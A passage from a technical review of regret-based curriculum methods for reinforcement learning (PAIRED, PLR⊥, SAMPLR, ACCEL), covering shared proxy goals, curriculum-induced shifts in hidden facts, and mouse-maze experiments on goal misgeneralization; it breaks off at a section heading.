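The mouse example shows when the regret estimate would reveal a proxy. The reasoning below is based on PAIRED's rules and the same assumptions as before, not on experimental results.

Suppose the protagonist always goes to the corner but the antagonist looks for the cheese. If the cheese is in the corner, both score 1 and the estimated regret is 0. If the cheese is elsewhere, the antagonist scores 1 and the protagonist 0, so the estimate is 1, the highest possible value. The generator learns to place the cheese away from the corner more often, and the protagonist keeps losing reward until it changes its behaviour.

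Now suppose both mice go to the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, they both score 0, so the estimated regret is 0. The protagonist's true regret is still 1, but the estimate is the same as for a maze with the cheese walled off. The generator's reward is 0 wherever it puts the cheese, so it has no incentive to move the cheese out of the corner.

| Antagonist | Protagonist | True regret, cheese elsewhere | Estimated regret, cheese elsewhere |
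|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks cheese | Goes to corner | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to corner | Goes to corner | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to corner | Seeks cheese | 0 | −1 |
| Seeks cheese | Seeks cheese | 0 | 0 |

In the row with the negative estimate, the protagonist has learned about the cheese before the antagonist. The generator then loses reward by moving the cheese and may learn to put it back in the corner, which would give the protagonist less practice in the levels that taught it the true goal. In their best maze runs, Dennis and colleagues replaced negative estimates with zero, which removes this penalty but still gives the generator no reward for moving the cheese.

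Two mice that always go to the corner can be in a Nash equilibrium with a generator that always puts the cheese there. Both mice already earn the maximum of 1, and moving the cheese would produce no regret because both would miss it. Regret would arise only if the generator moved the cheese and the antagonist started going after it at the same time. The joint condition in the minimax-regret proof rules out this equilibrium, but PAIRED updates the networks separately and has no step that enforces the condition.

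Accidental successes could break the deadlock if the regret estimate uses the antagonist's best attempt. Suppose each corner mouse has a 10% chance of finding cheese placed outside the corner in any attempt, and each makes five independent attempts. The antagonist finds it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, and the protagonist's expected average is 0.1. The expected estimate is therefore about 0.31, even though the two mice behave identically. The estimate is still 0 when the cheese is in the corner, so the generator would get some reward for moving it to places where the mice occasionally find it. With average returns for both mice, the expected estimate would be 0 everywhere.

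The same effect would favour any maze where success depends on luck, whether or not a proxy is involved. It disappears when the mice never reach the cheese by accident, which may happen in a large maze once their behaviour is nearly deterministic.

### How likely are two agents to share a proxy?

In the maze experiments, the protagonist and the antagonist had the same network architecture and learning algorithm, and they trained on the same levels. If a proxy is easier to learn than the true goal, both agents are under the same pressure to learn it. They differ mainly in their networks' random starting values and the random actions they take during training.

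Evidence from ordinary training suggests that this randomness sometimes matters. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes, changing only the random seed. They then replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem. Most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and still navigated competently. With a green line instead of the red one, many agents preferred the line and others the gem.

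This is largely because a yellow object appears in both the red and the green channel of the image, so an agent can learn to find it through either one. After retraining on plain black backgrounds, many agents showed no strong preference, and the rest split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. In a further set of 512 agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found some behaviours in only one agent.

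The chance that two agents learn the same proxy would therefore depend on how many equally easy proxies there are. If 90% of independently trained agents learned to go to the corner, a protagonist that did so would have a matching antagonist 90% of the time. With an even split between two proxies, the agents would match half the time. The chance could be higher in PAIRED because its two agents train on identical levels, whereas changing the seed in the colour experiments also changed the levels.

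Different proxies are not enough by themselves, either, because the antagonist must earn more reward than the protagonist somewhere. Suppose the protagonist runs to the top left and the antagonist to the top right. The generator can then earn 1 by putting the cheese in the top right, which would expose the protagonist's habit. The protagonist could respond by learning to check both corners. But neither mouse would find cheese in the middle of the maze, so the regret estimate there would be 0.

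The antagonist has an incentive to abandon a proxy, since finding the cheese in more places raises its return. But the protagonist has the same incentive, and it applies only in levels where the cheese is away from the corner. If both mice just head for the corner, the generator has little or no reason to build those levels. The best time to learn the true goal may be early in training, when the generator still places objects more or less at random. If the generator's designs narrow before either mouse has learned to look for cheese, both mice are more likely to learn the same proxy.

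On the other hand, PAIRED can enlarge small differences between the agents. If the antagonist is slightly better at finding moved cheese, the generator earns reward by moving it, and the resulting levels give both mice more practice at finding it. The generator will move the cheese only if no other difference between the agents earns it more reward. An antagonist that is much better at getting through narrow passages could lead the generator to make mazes full of them, with the cheese still in the corner.

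Published measurements of the gap between the two agents compare their returns rather than the goals they learned. In a car-racing game, Mediratta and colleagues found that the protagonist's average return stayed below the antagonist's throughout training. After five million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. The generator had exploited an early difference between them, and the protagonist never recovered. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern in that game.

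In mazes with 25 pieces of wall, Mediratta and colleagues found very little difference between the agents' training returns. Jiang and colleagues reported a higher return for the antagonist in such mazes, with the gap rising and falling as the generator found new weaknesses. These results show that identical learning rules don't guarantee identical performance. They can't show how often the agents share a proxy, because two mice could earn equal returns whether both seek the cheese competently or both always run to the corner.

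The effect of imitation would depend on which agent copies the other and what goal the copied agent pursues. A protagonist that copies a cheese-seeking antagonist can learn directly to abandon its proxy, but copying an antagonist that goes to the corner strengthens the habit they share. Mediratta and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent imitates the other. This could pull a cheese-seeking antagonist towards the corner and remove the difference that PAIRED needs to detect the problem. In their car-racing tests, mutual imitation combined with the variety bonus gave the best results, so a change that improves agents' performance could still make a shared proxy harder to detect.

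Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested regret-based generators in mazes with a known proxy, but did not test PAIRED. They suggest a separate policy network as one way to estimate the best achievable return. A test of that idea would need to move the cheese and record where both agents go, since their returns can be equal when both go to the wrong place.

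## Hidden fruit and black ice: how a curriculum distorts what the agent expects

Robust prioritized level replay, usually written PLR⊥, estimates regret without PAIRED's second agent. It generates levels at random, scores them by the agent's own results, and trains the agent on the highest-scoring ones.

This selection changes how often each kind of level occurs. If a mouse can see the cheese, extra levels with the cheese outside the corner are useful practice. But when an important fact about the level is hidden, the agent has to guess, and the best guess depends on how often that fact holds. An agent trained on selected levels learns the frequencies in the selection, which may be wrong for the environment where people will use the agent.

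### How PLR⊥ chooses levels

PLR⊥ keeps a buffer, which is a store of fixed size for the levels with the highest scores so far. Before each attempt, it chooses at random between two procedures:

1. It generates a new level, lets the agent attempt it and scores the result. The level enters the buffer if its score is high enough, but the agent's policy does not change.
2. It draws a level from the buffer, lets the agent attempt it and trains the agent on the result. It then updates the level's score.

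The draw favours levels with high scores. It also favours levels the agent has not attempted for a long time, because their scores may be out of date. As the agent masters a level, its score falls and a new level can take its place.

Ideally, the score would be the agent's regret, but calculating that requires knowing the best possible return. Jiang and colleagues, who introduced PLR⊥ in 2021, proposed two substitutes that use the critic's predictions of future reward. One averages the amounts by which the agent did better than predicted. The other subtracts the prediction from the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, warns that both estimates tend to be too low while the agent is weak and can be above zero when it is optimal.

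It may seem wasteful to run the agent in new levels without training on them. The original version, PLR, did train on them, but this weakens the theoretical guarantee. Suppose a fraction p of the training comes from replayed levels and the rest from new ones. At a Nash equilibrium, the agent's largest regret could then exceed the lowest achievable value by up to

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the upper and lower limits on returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and p is 0.5, the excess could be as large as 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. PLR⊥ trains only on replayed levels, which removes this term and makes the equilibrium policy a minimax-regret policy.

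As with PAIRED, there is no proof that training reaches an equilibrium. But in the car-racing game, PLR⊥ did significantly better than PLR on unfamiliar tracks with half as many training updates. Minimax regret is still a standard objective, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

PLR⊥ can replay only levels that its random generator has produced, so in the mouse mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues it could not itself move the cheese.

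### When the frequency of a hidden fact matters

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied what happens when a curriculum changes how often each hidden fact holds. They use the term "curriculum-induced covariate shift" for the general mismatch between the training distribution and the true distribution, meaning the distribution where people will use the agent.

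Almost every curriculum causes some shift, and most shifts are harmless. Jiang and colleagues call a shift problematic if, after some history of observations and actions, the best policy under the curriculum's frequencies differs from the best policy under the true ones. For a history τ, the expected future return of a policy π is proportional to

Σ P(θ) · P(τ | θ) · V(π; τ, θ)

The sum runs over all levels θ. P(θ) is how often the level occurs, P(τ | θ) is the probability of the history τ in that level, and V is the return the policy would earn from then on. The curriculum changes only P(θ).

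If the history rules out every level but one, the sum has a single term. P(θ) then multiplies every policy's return by the same number, so it can't change which policy is best. If several levels remain possible and the best action differs between them, their frequencies can affect which policy is best.

Suppose a car's sensor gives a warning on 80% of icy stretches of road and 10% of dry ones. If 5% of stretches are icy, the probability of ice after a warning is about 0.30. If the curriculum makes half of them icy, it rises to about 0.89. A car trained on this curriculum might brake at every warning, although most warnings on ordinary roads would be false alarms. If the car could see the ice, the probability would be 1 in both cases and the curriculum would do no harm.

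This argument assumes that the curriculum and the true distribution contain the same levels, at different frequencies. If the curriculum leaves out some levels, the agent may do badly in them even when nothing is hidden.

A shift is harmless, for example, when the mouse can see the cheese, because looking for the cheese is the best policy whether it is outside the corner in 1% of levels or in 50%.

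A visible feature can still cause trouble if it is only a sign of something hidden. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example from a game in which the agent pushes a box to a target. A hidden variable determines both the colour of the box and the reward. Pushing the box onto the target earns 10 points when the box is yellow and loses 10 when it is blue, and blue is three times as common.

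Suppose the generator paints every box yellow to make the task easier. The hidden variable still determines the reward, so pushing a yellow box now earns 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5 points on average, and the best policy in these levels is never to push. Li and colleagues tested four curriculum methods that fixed the colour this way, including PLR, and the resulting agents failed to learn to push yellow boxes to the target. The generator had created a combination that never occurs in the original game, a yellow box with a penalty, so the assumption of shared levels no longer held. Changing only the starting positions of the agent and the box would have been safe.

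### Apple or banana

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of hidden facts with a task in which the agent goes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. To move between rooms, it has to kick a locked door until it opens. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and nothing the agent can observe indicates which. A correct apple earns 3 points and a correct banana earns 10. The wrong fruit earns nothing, and eating either fruit ends the attempt.

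In the main experiment, the apple is correct with probability 0.7. An agent that always eats the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points on average, and one that always eats the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The best policy is therefore to eat the banana, even though it is usually the wrong fruit.

If the apple is correct with probability q, the two choices are equally good when 3q = 10(1 − q), so q = 10/13, or about 0.77. Above that, the apple is better. A curriculum only has to raise the share of apple levels from 70% to more than 77% to reverse the best choice.

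A generator that looks for regret has a reason to do this. The following table assumes that the agent always reaches the fruit and ignores discounting:

| Agent's habit | Regret if the apple is correct | Regret if the banana is correct | Average return when q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always eats the apple | 0 | 10 | 2.10 |
| Always eats the banana | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Eats the apple with probability 3/13 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.79 |

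If the agent always eats the banana, only apple levels produce regret, so the generator chooses more of them. Once they make up more than 10/13 of training, the agent earns more by switching to the apple. Then only banana levels produce regret, the generator chooses those, and the agent has a reason to switch back.

Eating the apple with probability 3/13 gives the smallest possible maximum regret, 30/13 (about 2.31), so a regret-maximizing generator would lead to this policy at equilibrium. But the policy earns only 2.79 points on average under the true distribution, less than the 3.0 from always eating the banana. Better training would not remove this shortfall, because it comes from the objective.

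The agent can't tell the two kinds of level apart, so it can't reduce its regret to zero in both. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case with two mazes that look the same but require opposite turns.

In the experiment, the share of apple levels in the PLR⊥ curriculum did swing widely. After 200 million training steps, PLR⊥ had the lowest returns of the methods tested. Domain randomization levelled off at an average return of about 1.0, although it used the true frequencies throughout. Its agent's main difficulty was probably learning to get through the rooms, which a curriculum can help with.

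Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple fix called naive grounding. PLR⊥ still chose the room layouts, but the correct fruit came from the true distribution, so the apple was correct 70% of the time. The agent solved levels with more rooms than agents trained with the other methods, and it learned to eat the banana whenever it reached the end. Since both versions of PLR⊥ could choose the layouts, the result suggests that letting PLR⊥ control the hidden fruit caused much of the damage.

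The harm also depended on how close the true frequency was to the switching point. In further runs with the apple correct in 50% or 30% of levels, the curriculum needed a larger shift to reverse the best choice, and naive grounding had a smaller advantage.

### Black ice

The second experiment used a car-racing game with black ice, which the agent can't see. Each piece of track is icy with some probability, and the car can't brake or accelerate on the ice. The probability varies from track to track but averages 1/16, or about 6%. The agent earns points for each piece of track it covers and loses a little for every time step.

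PLR⊥, a regret-based curriculum, showed the agent less ice than domain randomization did, even though icy tracks are harder. Too much ice would have made the agent drive too cautiously on ordinary roads.

Jiang and colleagues think this is because regret grows with the return a level makes possible. Suppose a good driver can earn 800 points on a clear track and 200 on an icy one. An agent that earns 640 on the clear track and 100 on the icy one has regrets of 160 and 100. A generator that ranks levels by regret therefore puts the clear track first, even though the agent earns 80% of the available points there and only half on the icy track. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the curriculum used an estimate of regret that may have had its own bias.

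After training, they tested the agents on long Formula 1 tracks the agents had never driven. The table shows average returns over ten runs, with standard errors. SAMPLR, in the last column, is Jiang and colleagues' more elaborate fix.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | PLR⊥ | PLR⊥ with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
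| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

On the true distribution, PLR⊥ scored 38 points lower than domain randomization. The standard error of that difference is about 31 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The gap between PLR⊥ and naive grounding is much clearer. It is also more informative, because the two methods differ only in what controls the ice.

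Naive grounding, however, keeps ice at its true frequency, so the agent rarely practises on very icy tracks. Lack of practice didn't matter in the fruit task, because the hidden fact affected only the final reward and apple levels required no special skill, but driving on ice does. SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding on the true distribution and much better at 40% and 60% ice. It also showed the agent more ice than the other methods did.

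### How SAMPLR separates practice from expectation

SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched PLR, lets the curriculum choose unusual levels but corrects what the agent learns from them. In the ice experiment, it works as follows:

1. PLR⊥ selects a track from its buffer, perhaps one with a lot of ice.
2. As the agent drives, a belief model calculates how likely ice is on the rest of the track. It starts from the true distribution and takes into account the ice the car has met so far.
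3. A second simulator copies the exact physical state of the first. It then draws new ice for the pieces of track the car has not reached, using the probabilities from the belief model.
4. The agent's action runs in the second simulator, which returns a reward and a next state. Jiang and colleagues call this a fictitious transition.
5. The learning algorithm trains the agent on the fictitious transitions. It also uses them to update the track's regret score.

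For this task, the belief model can be exact. The true distribution of the ice probability is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 15. After the car has crossed m icy pieces and n clear ones, the parameters become 1 + m and 15 + n, and the expected probability of ice on the next piece is

(1 + m) / (16 + m + n)

At the start, this is 1/16, or about 6%. After five icy and five clear pieces, it is 6/26, or about 23%. The selected track may be half covered in ice, but the agent trains on what a driver with the same experience should expect on a track from the true distribution. It still practises in situations that are rare under that distribution, such as having already slid several times.

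SAMPLR is based on earlier work on cooperative games. Agents that train together can learn to read hidden information from each other's arbitrary moves, but this fails with new partners. A generator is like a partner who makes a single move, choosing the level at the start. SAMPLR makes the agent learn as if this choice had followed the true distribution.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for SAMPLR's objective is also optimal under the true distribution, after every history that can occur in training. They also prove a stronger result for an approximate equilibrium with a regret-maximizing generator. For the histories that arise in any one level, however rare, no other policy can improve the agent's future return, averaged over the hidden facts that are still possible, by more than a small amount ε. Ordinary training on the true distribution guarantees only that the overall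 average is within ε of the best, and a rare icy track may hardly affect that average.

The proof doesn't show that training will reach such an equilibrium. SAMPLR also needs a simulator that can be reset to any given state and knowledge of the true distribution, either of which may be unavailable. Developers could estimate the distribution from data, but Jiang and colleagues point out that the agent would then inherit any bias in the estimate. In their driving experiments, SAMPLR took 42 hours to train, compared with 24 for the other methods.

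### A wrong goal or a wrong belief?

Jiang describes avoiding harmful shifts as an alignment problem, meaning that the policy should fit the randomness of the environment where people use it. But an agent with wrong expectations may still be pursuing the true goal, rather than a proxy, and misjudging how to achieve it. Like "goal", "belief" here describes the agent's behaviour, and the network need not store a probability anywhere.

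Suppose the fruit agent always eats the apple. It may want as many points as possible but expect the apple to be correct in 85% of levels, which would make the apple worth 2.55 points and the banana 1.5. It may have accurate expectations but want to pick the correct fruit as often as possible, regardless of the points. Or it may just want apples. Only the first of these agents has the true goal, but all three behave identically, so recording more of their choices in the same task would not tell them apart.

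Good behaviour is ambiguous too. An agent that always eats the banana may have the true goal and accurate expectations, or its goal may just be to eat bananas.

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour face the same problem. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people explained an agent's choice of where to eat by both its preferences and its false beliefs about which places were open. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a network that predicts what other agents will do from their past behaviour. When those agents were blind, their movements did not reveal their preferences, so the network could only use its prior estimate.

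Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) formalize this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an agent maximizes a known goal and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment. Even then, two different models of the world can fit everything an observer has seen yet lead to opposite decisions in a new environment.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two medical treatments. They calculate the lowest advantage the system could assign to one treatment over the other when conditions change, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the system's goal is known, this lower limit is −0.4, so an observer can't be sure which treatment it will choose. If the system might have a proxy goal that usually agrees with the measured outcome, the limit falls to −0.64. With no assumption about how the two are related, it falls to −1, and past behaviour gives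 no information about the choice.

A wrong goal and a wrong belief call for different remedies. SAMPLR can correct a wrong belief by restoring the true frequencies. It would not help a mouse that can see the whole maze but has learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese, because there is no hidden fact to resample. Naive grounding could even make this problem worse. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes under the true distribution, keeping it there in 99% of training levels would stop the generator from exposing the proxy.

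If the mouse could see only the squares next to it, going to the corner first could be the best way to find the cheese. A generator that usually put the cheese elsewhere would then teach the mouse to search in the wrong order. The same change in the curriculum could therefore correct a proxy goal in one maze and create a false expectation in another.

### Tests that could tell them apart

To separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief, an experimenter has to control what the agent expects. In the fruit task, one way would be to put a sign in the final room. The table shows what each agent would do, assuming it understands and trusts the sign:

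| What the agent pursues | No sign | Sign: the banana is correct | Sign: the apple is correct with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most points, but it expects the apple in 85% of levels | Apple | Banana | Banana |
| Picking the correct fruit as often as possible | Apple | Banana | Apple |
| Eating apples | Apple | Apple | Apple |

A sign that gives the answer identifies the agent that wants apples. The other two agents respond to it in the same way, because picking the correct fruit also earns the most points. They choose differently when the sign gives a probability, since the banana is worth more on average even though the apple is more likely to be correct.

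The test works only if the agent has learned to use signs. Otherwise, it might keep eating apples because it can't read the sign, which would be a capability failure. Teaching it to read signs in the fruit room might change the goal under test, because those levels would reward following the sign over eating apples. It would be safer to teach the agent about signs in a different task, such as choosing between doors, and then check that it can use them in unfamiliar places.

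The experimenter could also let the agent discover its mistake by offering several choices in a row with the same correct fruit. After a few apples that earned nothing, an agent with the true goal but a wrong expectation should try the banana, while one that wants apples should keep choosing them. This again requires an agent that has learned to use such feedback. In the original task, the attempt ends after one bite, so the agent can never correct itself.

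Cautious driving is just as hard to interpret. A car that goes slowly on a dry road may expect ice, or it may have learned to drive slowly for its own sake. Giving it reliable information that the road is free of ice would help distinguish the two, but only if it had learned to use that information. Jiang and colleagues did not run such tests. Their results show that hidden frequencies can distort an agent's decisions and that correcting for them improves its returns, but not whether any of the agents had also learned a proxy goal.

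## Mouse mazes: does maximizing regret remove proxy goals?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a real version of the thought experiment about the mouse that runs to the corner. They trained mice in mazes where a proxy goal worked in nearly every training level, then recorded where the mice went once it stopped working. They compared domain randomization with two regret-based generators, PLR⊥ and ACCEL, and proved two theorems about what each approach allows.

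The regret-based generators removed the proxy goal in many settings where domain randomization did not. They failed when the levels that expose the proxy goal were too rare for them to find, or when they could not generate such levels.

### Levels that separate the two goals

The definitions compare two reward functions in the same level. As before, V(π; θ) is the expected return of a policy π in a level θ under the true goal, and Ṽ(π; θ) is the return the same policy would earn if it were rewarded for the proxy goal, such as reaching the top-left corner.

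A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes Ṽ there also maximizes V. It is C-distinguishing, for some number C ≥ 0, if at least one policy π satisfies both of these conditions:

Ṽ(π; θ) = max Ṽ(π′; θ)

V(π; θ) < max V(π′; θ) − C

Such a policy pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than C of the true reward. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse and far from the corner. In these mazes, each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999, so the best possible return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns 0. The maze is therefore C-distinguishing for any C below 0.98.

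The definition requires only one such policy. Another mouse could reach the corner just as quickly and then find the cheese without losing proxy reward, because the proxy counts only the first visit to the corner. A maze can also be non-distinguishing when the cheese is outside the corner. If walls block every route to the cheese, all policies earn 0 under the true goal, so all are optimal.

The theorems concern a change in how common C-distinguishing levels are. These levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β in deployment, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The main danger arises when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows in advance what the proxy is or which levels would expose it.

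### Why a high average return permits a proxy

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the theorems are about all policies that come within a tolerance ε of the best value of the training objective.

The first theorem is about maximizing the average return, as domain randomization does, and assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC of the true reward there.

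The proof constructs this policy. In each C-distinguishing level, it follows a policy that is optimal for the proxy and loses more than C. In every other level, it follows any policy that is optimal for the proxy. It can behave differently in each level because it sees the whole level. Its losses are then easy to bound:

1. In non-distinguishing levels, it loses nothing, by definition.
2. In distinguishing levels, it loses at most 1. These make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance.
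3. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

Suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.95 and C = 0.8. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, so it is acceptable. In deployment, it loses more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

If a generator raised the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.01 to 0.10, the same policy would lose more than 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 on average and fall outside the tolerance. A policy that follows the proxy only some of the time might still be acceptable. If it lost 0.8 in only a quarter of the distinguishing levels, its average loss would be exactly 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.02.

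Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, the theorem proves only that such a policy exists, not that training is likely to find it.

### What minimax regret guarantees

The second theorem is about minimizing the largest regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest value that any policy can achieve, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. This holds for any mix of the levels that the maximum covers. The proof has three steps:

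1. The agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can follow the best course of action in each one. That policy has zero regret everywhere, which means that the smallest achievable maximum is 0.
2. Any policy within the tolerance therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level.
3. Its average regret over any mix of levels is also at most ε, and this average is the gap between its return and the best possible return.

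In the example above, the policy loses at most 0.02 in deployment, whereas the average-return objective allows a loss of more than 0.76. The bound doesn't depend on α, β or C, or on what the proxy is.

However, a tolerance of 0.02 is much harder to meet for minimax regret than for average return. A mouse that always runs to the corner can get within 0.02 of the best average return because the mazes where it fails are rare. To get within 0.02 of minimax regret, a mouse has to do almost perfectly in every maze, including those it has practiced least. The theorem assumes that training has achieved this.

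Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. A policy can be within ε of the best return on every possible mix of levels only if it is within ε of minimax regret. Any training method that protects against every shift in that mix must therefore find one of these policies, whether or not it calculates regret.

Another version of the result allows for an imperfect generator. Suppose the agent's average regret on the generator's levels is within ε of the lowest possible, and within δ of the highest that any levels could produce against that agent. The loss in deployment is then at most ε + δ. For example, suppose the generator only produces mazes with the cheese in the corner, and the mouse always goes to the corner. The mouse can't do any better on those mazes, so ε is 0. But its regret is 0 on those mazes and 1 on some others, so δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

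If the agent can't see an important fact about the level, the first step of the proof fails and the bound becomes ε + g. Here g is the smallest achievable maximum regret minus the smallest average regret that any policy can achieve in deployment. In the earlier task with the hidden fruit, the smallest achievable maximum regret was about 2.31 points. Always eating the banana gives the lowest possible average regret, 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points. So g is about 0.21 points, exactly what the minimax-regret policy lost per attempt.

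Beukman and colleagues found a related problem in training. Once the agent's regret is as low as it can be in the worst levels, the generator keeps choosing those levels, and the agent stops improving in others where it still could. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' could deal with the extra term. In the mouse experiments below, the mouse sees the whole maze, so the term is zero.

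Both theorems measure losses relative to the best possible return. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* criticizes this general approach because an agent can fall short of the best outcome and still do some good. It argues that a definition of catastrophe also needs to account for what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. A mouse that sits in the corner loses nearly all of the available reward but does no damage, so a loss of 0.76 doesn't show whether the agent did any harm.

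### ACCEL: making more of the levels that cause regret

PLR⊥ can train the agent only on levels that its random generator has produced. To address this limitation, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues introduced Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL) in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022). ACCEL adds one step to PLR⊥. After training the agent on a level from the buffer, it makes a few random edits to a copy of that level, such as adding or removing walls. The agent attempts the edited copy without training on it, and the copy enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.

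Like POET, ACCEL creates new levels by changing old ones. But it trains a single agent on all of them and selects levels by regret, whereas POET requires scores between fixed limits. In the original maze experiments, ACCEL agents solved nearly all the test mazes, averaged over the middle half of the results, while PLR⊥ agents solved less than 80%. ACCEL has the same equilibrium guarantee as PLR⊥.

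ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so that small edits to a high-regret level produce more high-regret levels. This is only partly true for a mouse that always goes to the corner. If the cheese is at the bottom right, the mouse's regret stays near 1 when a wall moves, so ACCEL can edit one such maze into many others. But moving the cheese out of the corner makes the regret jump from 0 to nearly 1. The scores of mazes with the cheese in the corner don't indicate that this edit would be valuable, so ACCEL has to find its first distinguishing level by chance.

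### Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish

The experiments used mazes on a 13-by-13 grid, with a 25% chance of a wall in each square. The mouse received a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and had at most 128 steps to do so. Its input was a stack of grids that marked the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese.

In the first task, Cheese in the Corner, non-distinguishing levels have the cheese in the top-left corner. The other levels have it in a random open square. Most of these are distinguishing, but in a few, the cheese lands in the corner or the mouse can't reach it.

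The second task, Cheese on a Dish, adds a dish to the maze. In non-distinguishing levels, the cheese and the dish are in the same square, which varies from maze to maze. In the other levels, their positions are independent. Reaching either one ends the attempt, so a mouse that goes to the dish first gets no cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish's position in six identical grids and the cheese's in only one, which made the dish easier to learn than the cheese.

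They varied the share of distinguishing levels, α, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also ran each method at α = 0 and α = 1. Domain randomization trained directly on the resulting mix of levels, while PLR⊥ and ACCEL used it as their source of random levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change the walls and the mouse's starting square but not the position of the cheese or the dish. So ACCEL could make edited copies of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

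Both regret-based methods require the best possible return in a level. The experimenters tried estimating it with the highest return the mouse had achieved in that level, and also tried calculating it exactly with a program.

The mice used the same kind of neural network as in Langosco and colleagues' experiments, with no memory of earlier steps. Each mouse trained for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimization. Each setting had eight runs in Cheese in the Corner and three in Cheese on a Dish. After training, each mouse was tested on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

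### What the mice learned

The following table gives the shares of distinguishing levels at which the mice learned to go for the cheese:

| Training method | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | About 10% or more | About 1% or more |
| PLR⊥ and ACCEL, with either regret estimate | 1%, and lower for some versions | Some shares at which domain randomization failed |
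| ACCEL with exact regret | Every share above zero, down to 0.001% | Every share above zero, down to 0.001% |

Of the regret-based methods, PLR⊥ with estimated regret needed the largest share.

The experimenters also checked whether the mice failed the test because they lacked ability. The same mice still did well in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels, they scored highly on a proxy reward of 1 for reaching the corner or the dish, which no mouse had received in training. The mice were competently going to the wrong place, so this is a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

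As the theory suggests, PLR⊥ and ACCEL trained the mice on distinguishing levels more often than these levels occurred in the original mix, in both tasks. But the share of distinguishing levels in training also fell as α fell. Since the second theorem covers any α, this shows that training did not always get close to minimax regret.

The training settings indicate roughly how rare these levels were. In each training round, 256 copies of the mouse took 128 steps each, so a run of 200 million steps had about 6,100 rounds. ACCEL generated one batch of random mazes per round on average. If each batch contained 256 new mazes, a run produced about 1.6 million, of which only about 16 would come from the distinguishing generator at α = 0.00001.

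ACCEL with exact regret still taught the true goal at this share. Its edits could fill a buffer of 4,096 levels with variations on the few distinguishing mazes it had found. PLR⊥ generated about twice as many random mazes as ACCEL, so it would have found about 31 distinguishing ones, but it could only replay them.

Regret-based training took about 80 minutes per run, twice as long as domain randomization, because the mice also had to attempt levels they didn't train on. To see whether more training would close the gap, the experimenters ran domain randomization for up to 1.5 billion steps in Cheese on a Dish. At α = 0.001, the mice gradually stopped pursuing the dish. As α decreased further, the extra training helped less, and domain randomization still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage of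 regret-based training in this task.

The thresholds also depend on how easy the proxy is to learn. In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of grids showing the dish from 1 to 24. With a single grid, even domain randomization was fairly reliable at small α. Adding grids made domain randomization much more likely to produce mice that pursued the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The generators picked out distinguishing levels about equally often regardless of the number of grids. The 1% threshold in the table is therefore specific to a dish shown in six grids.

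### Remaining blind spots

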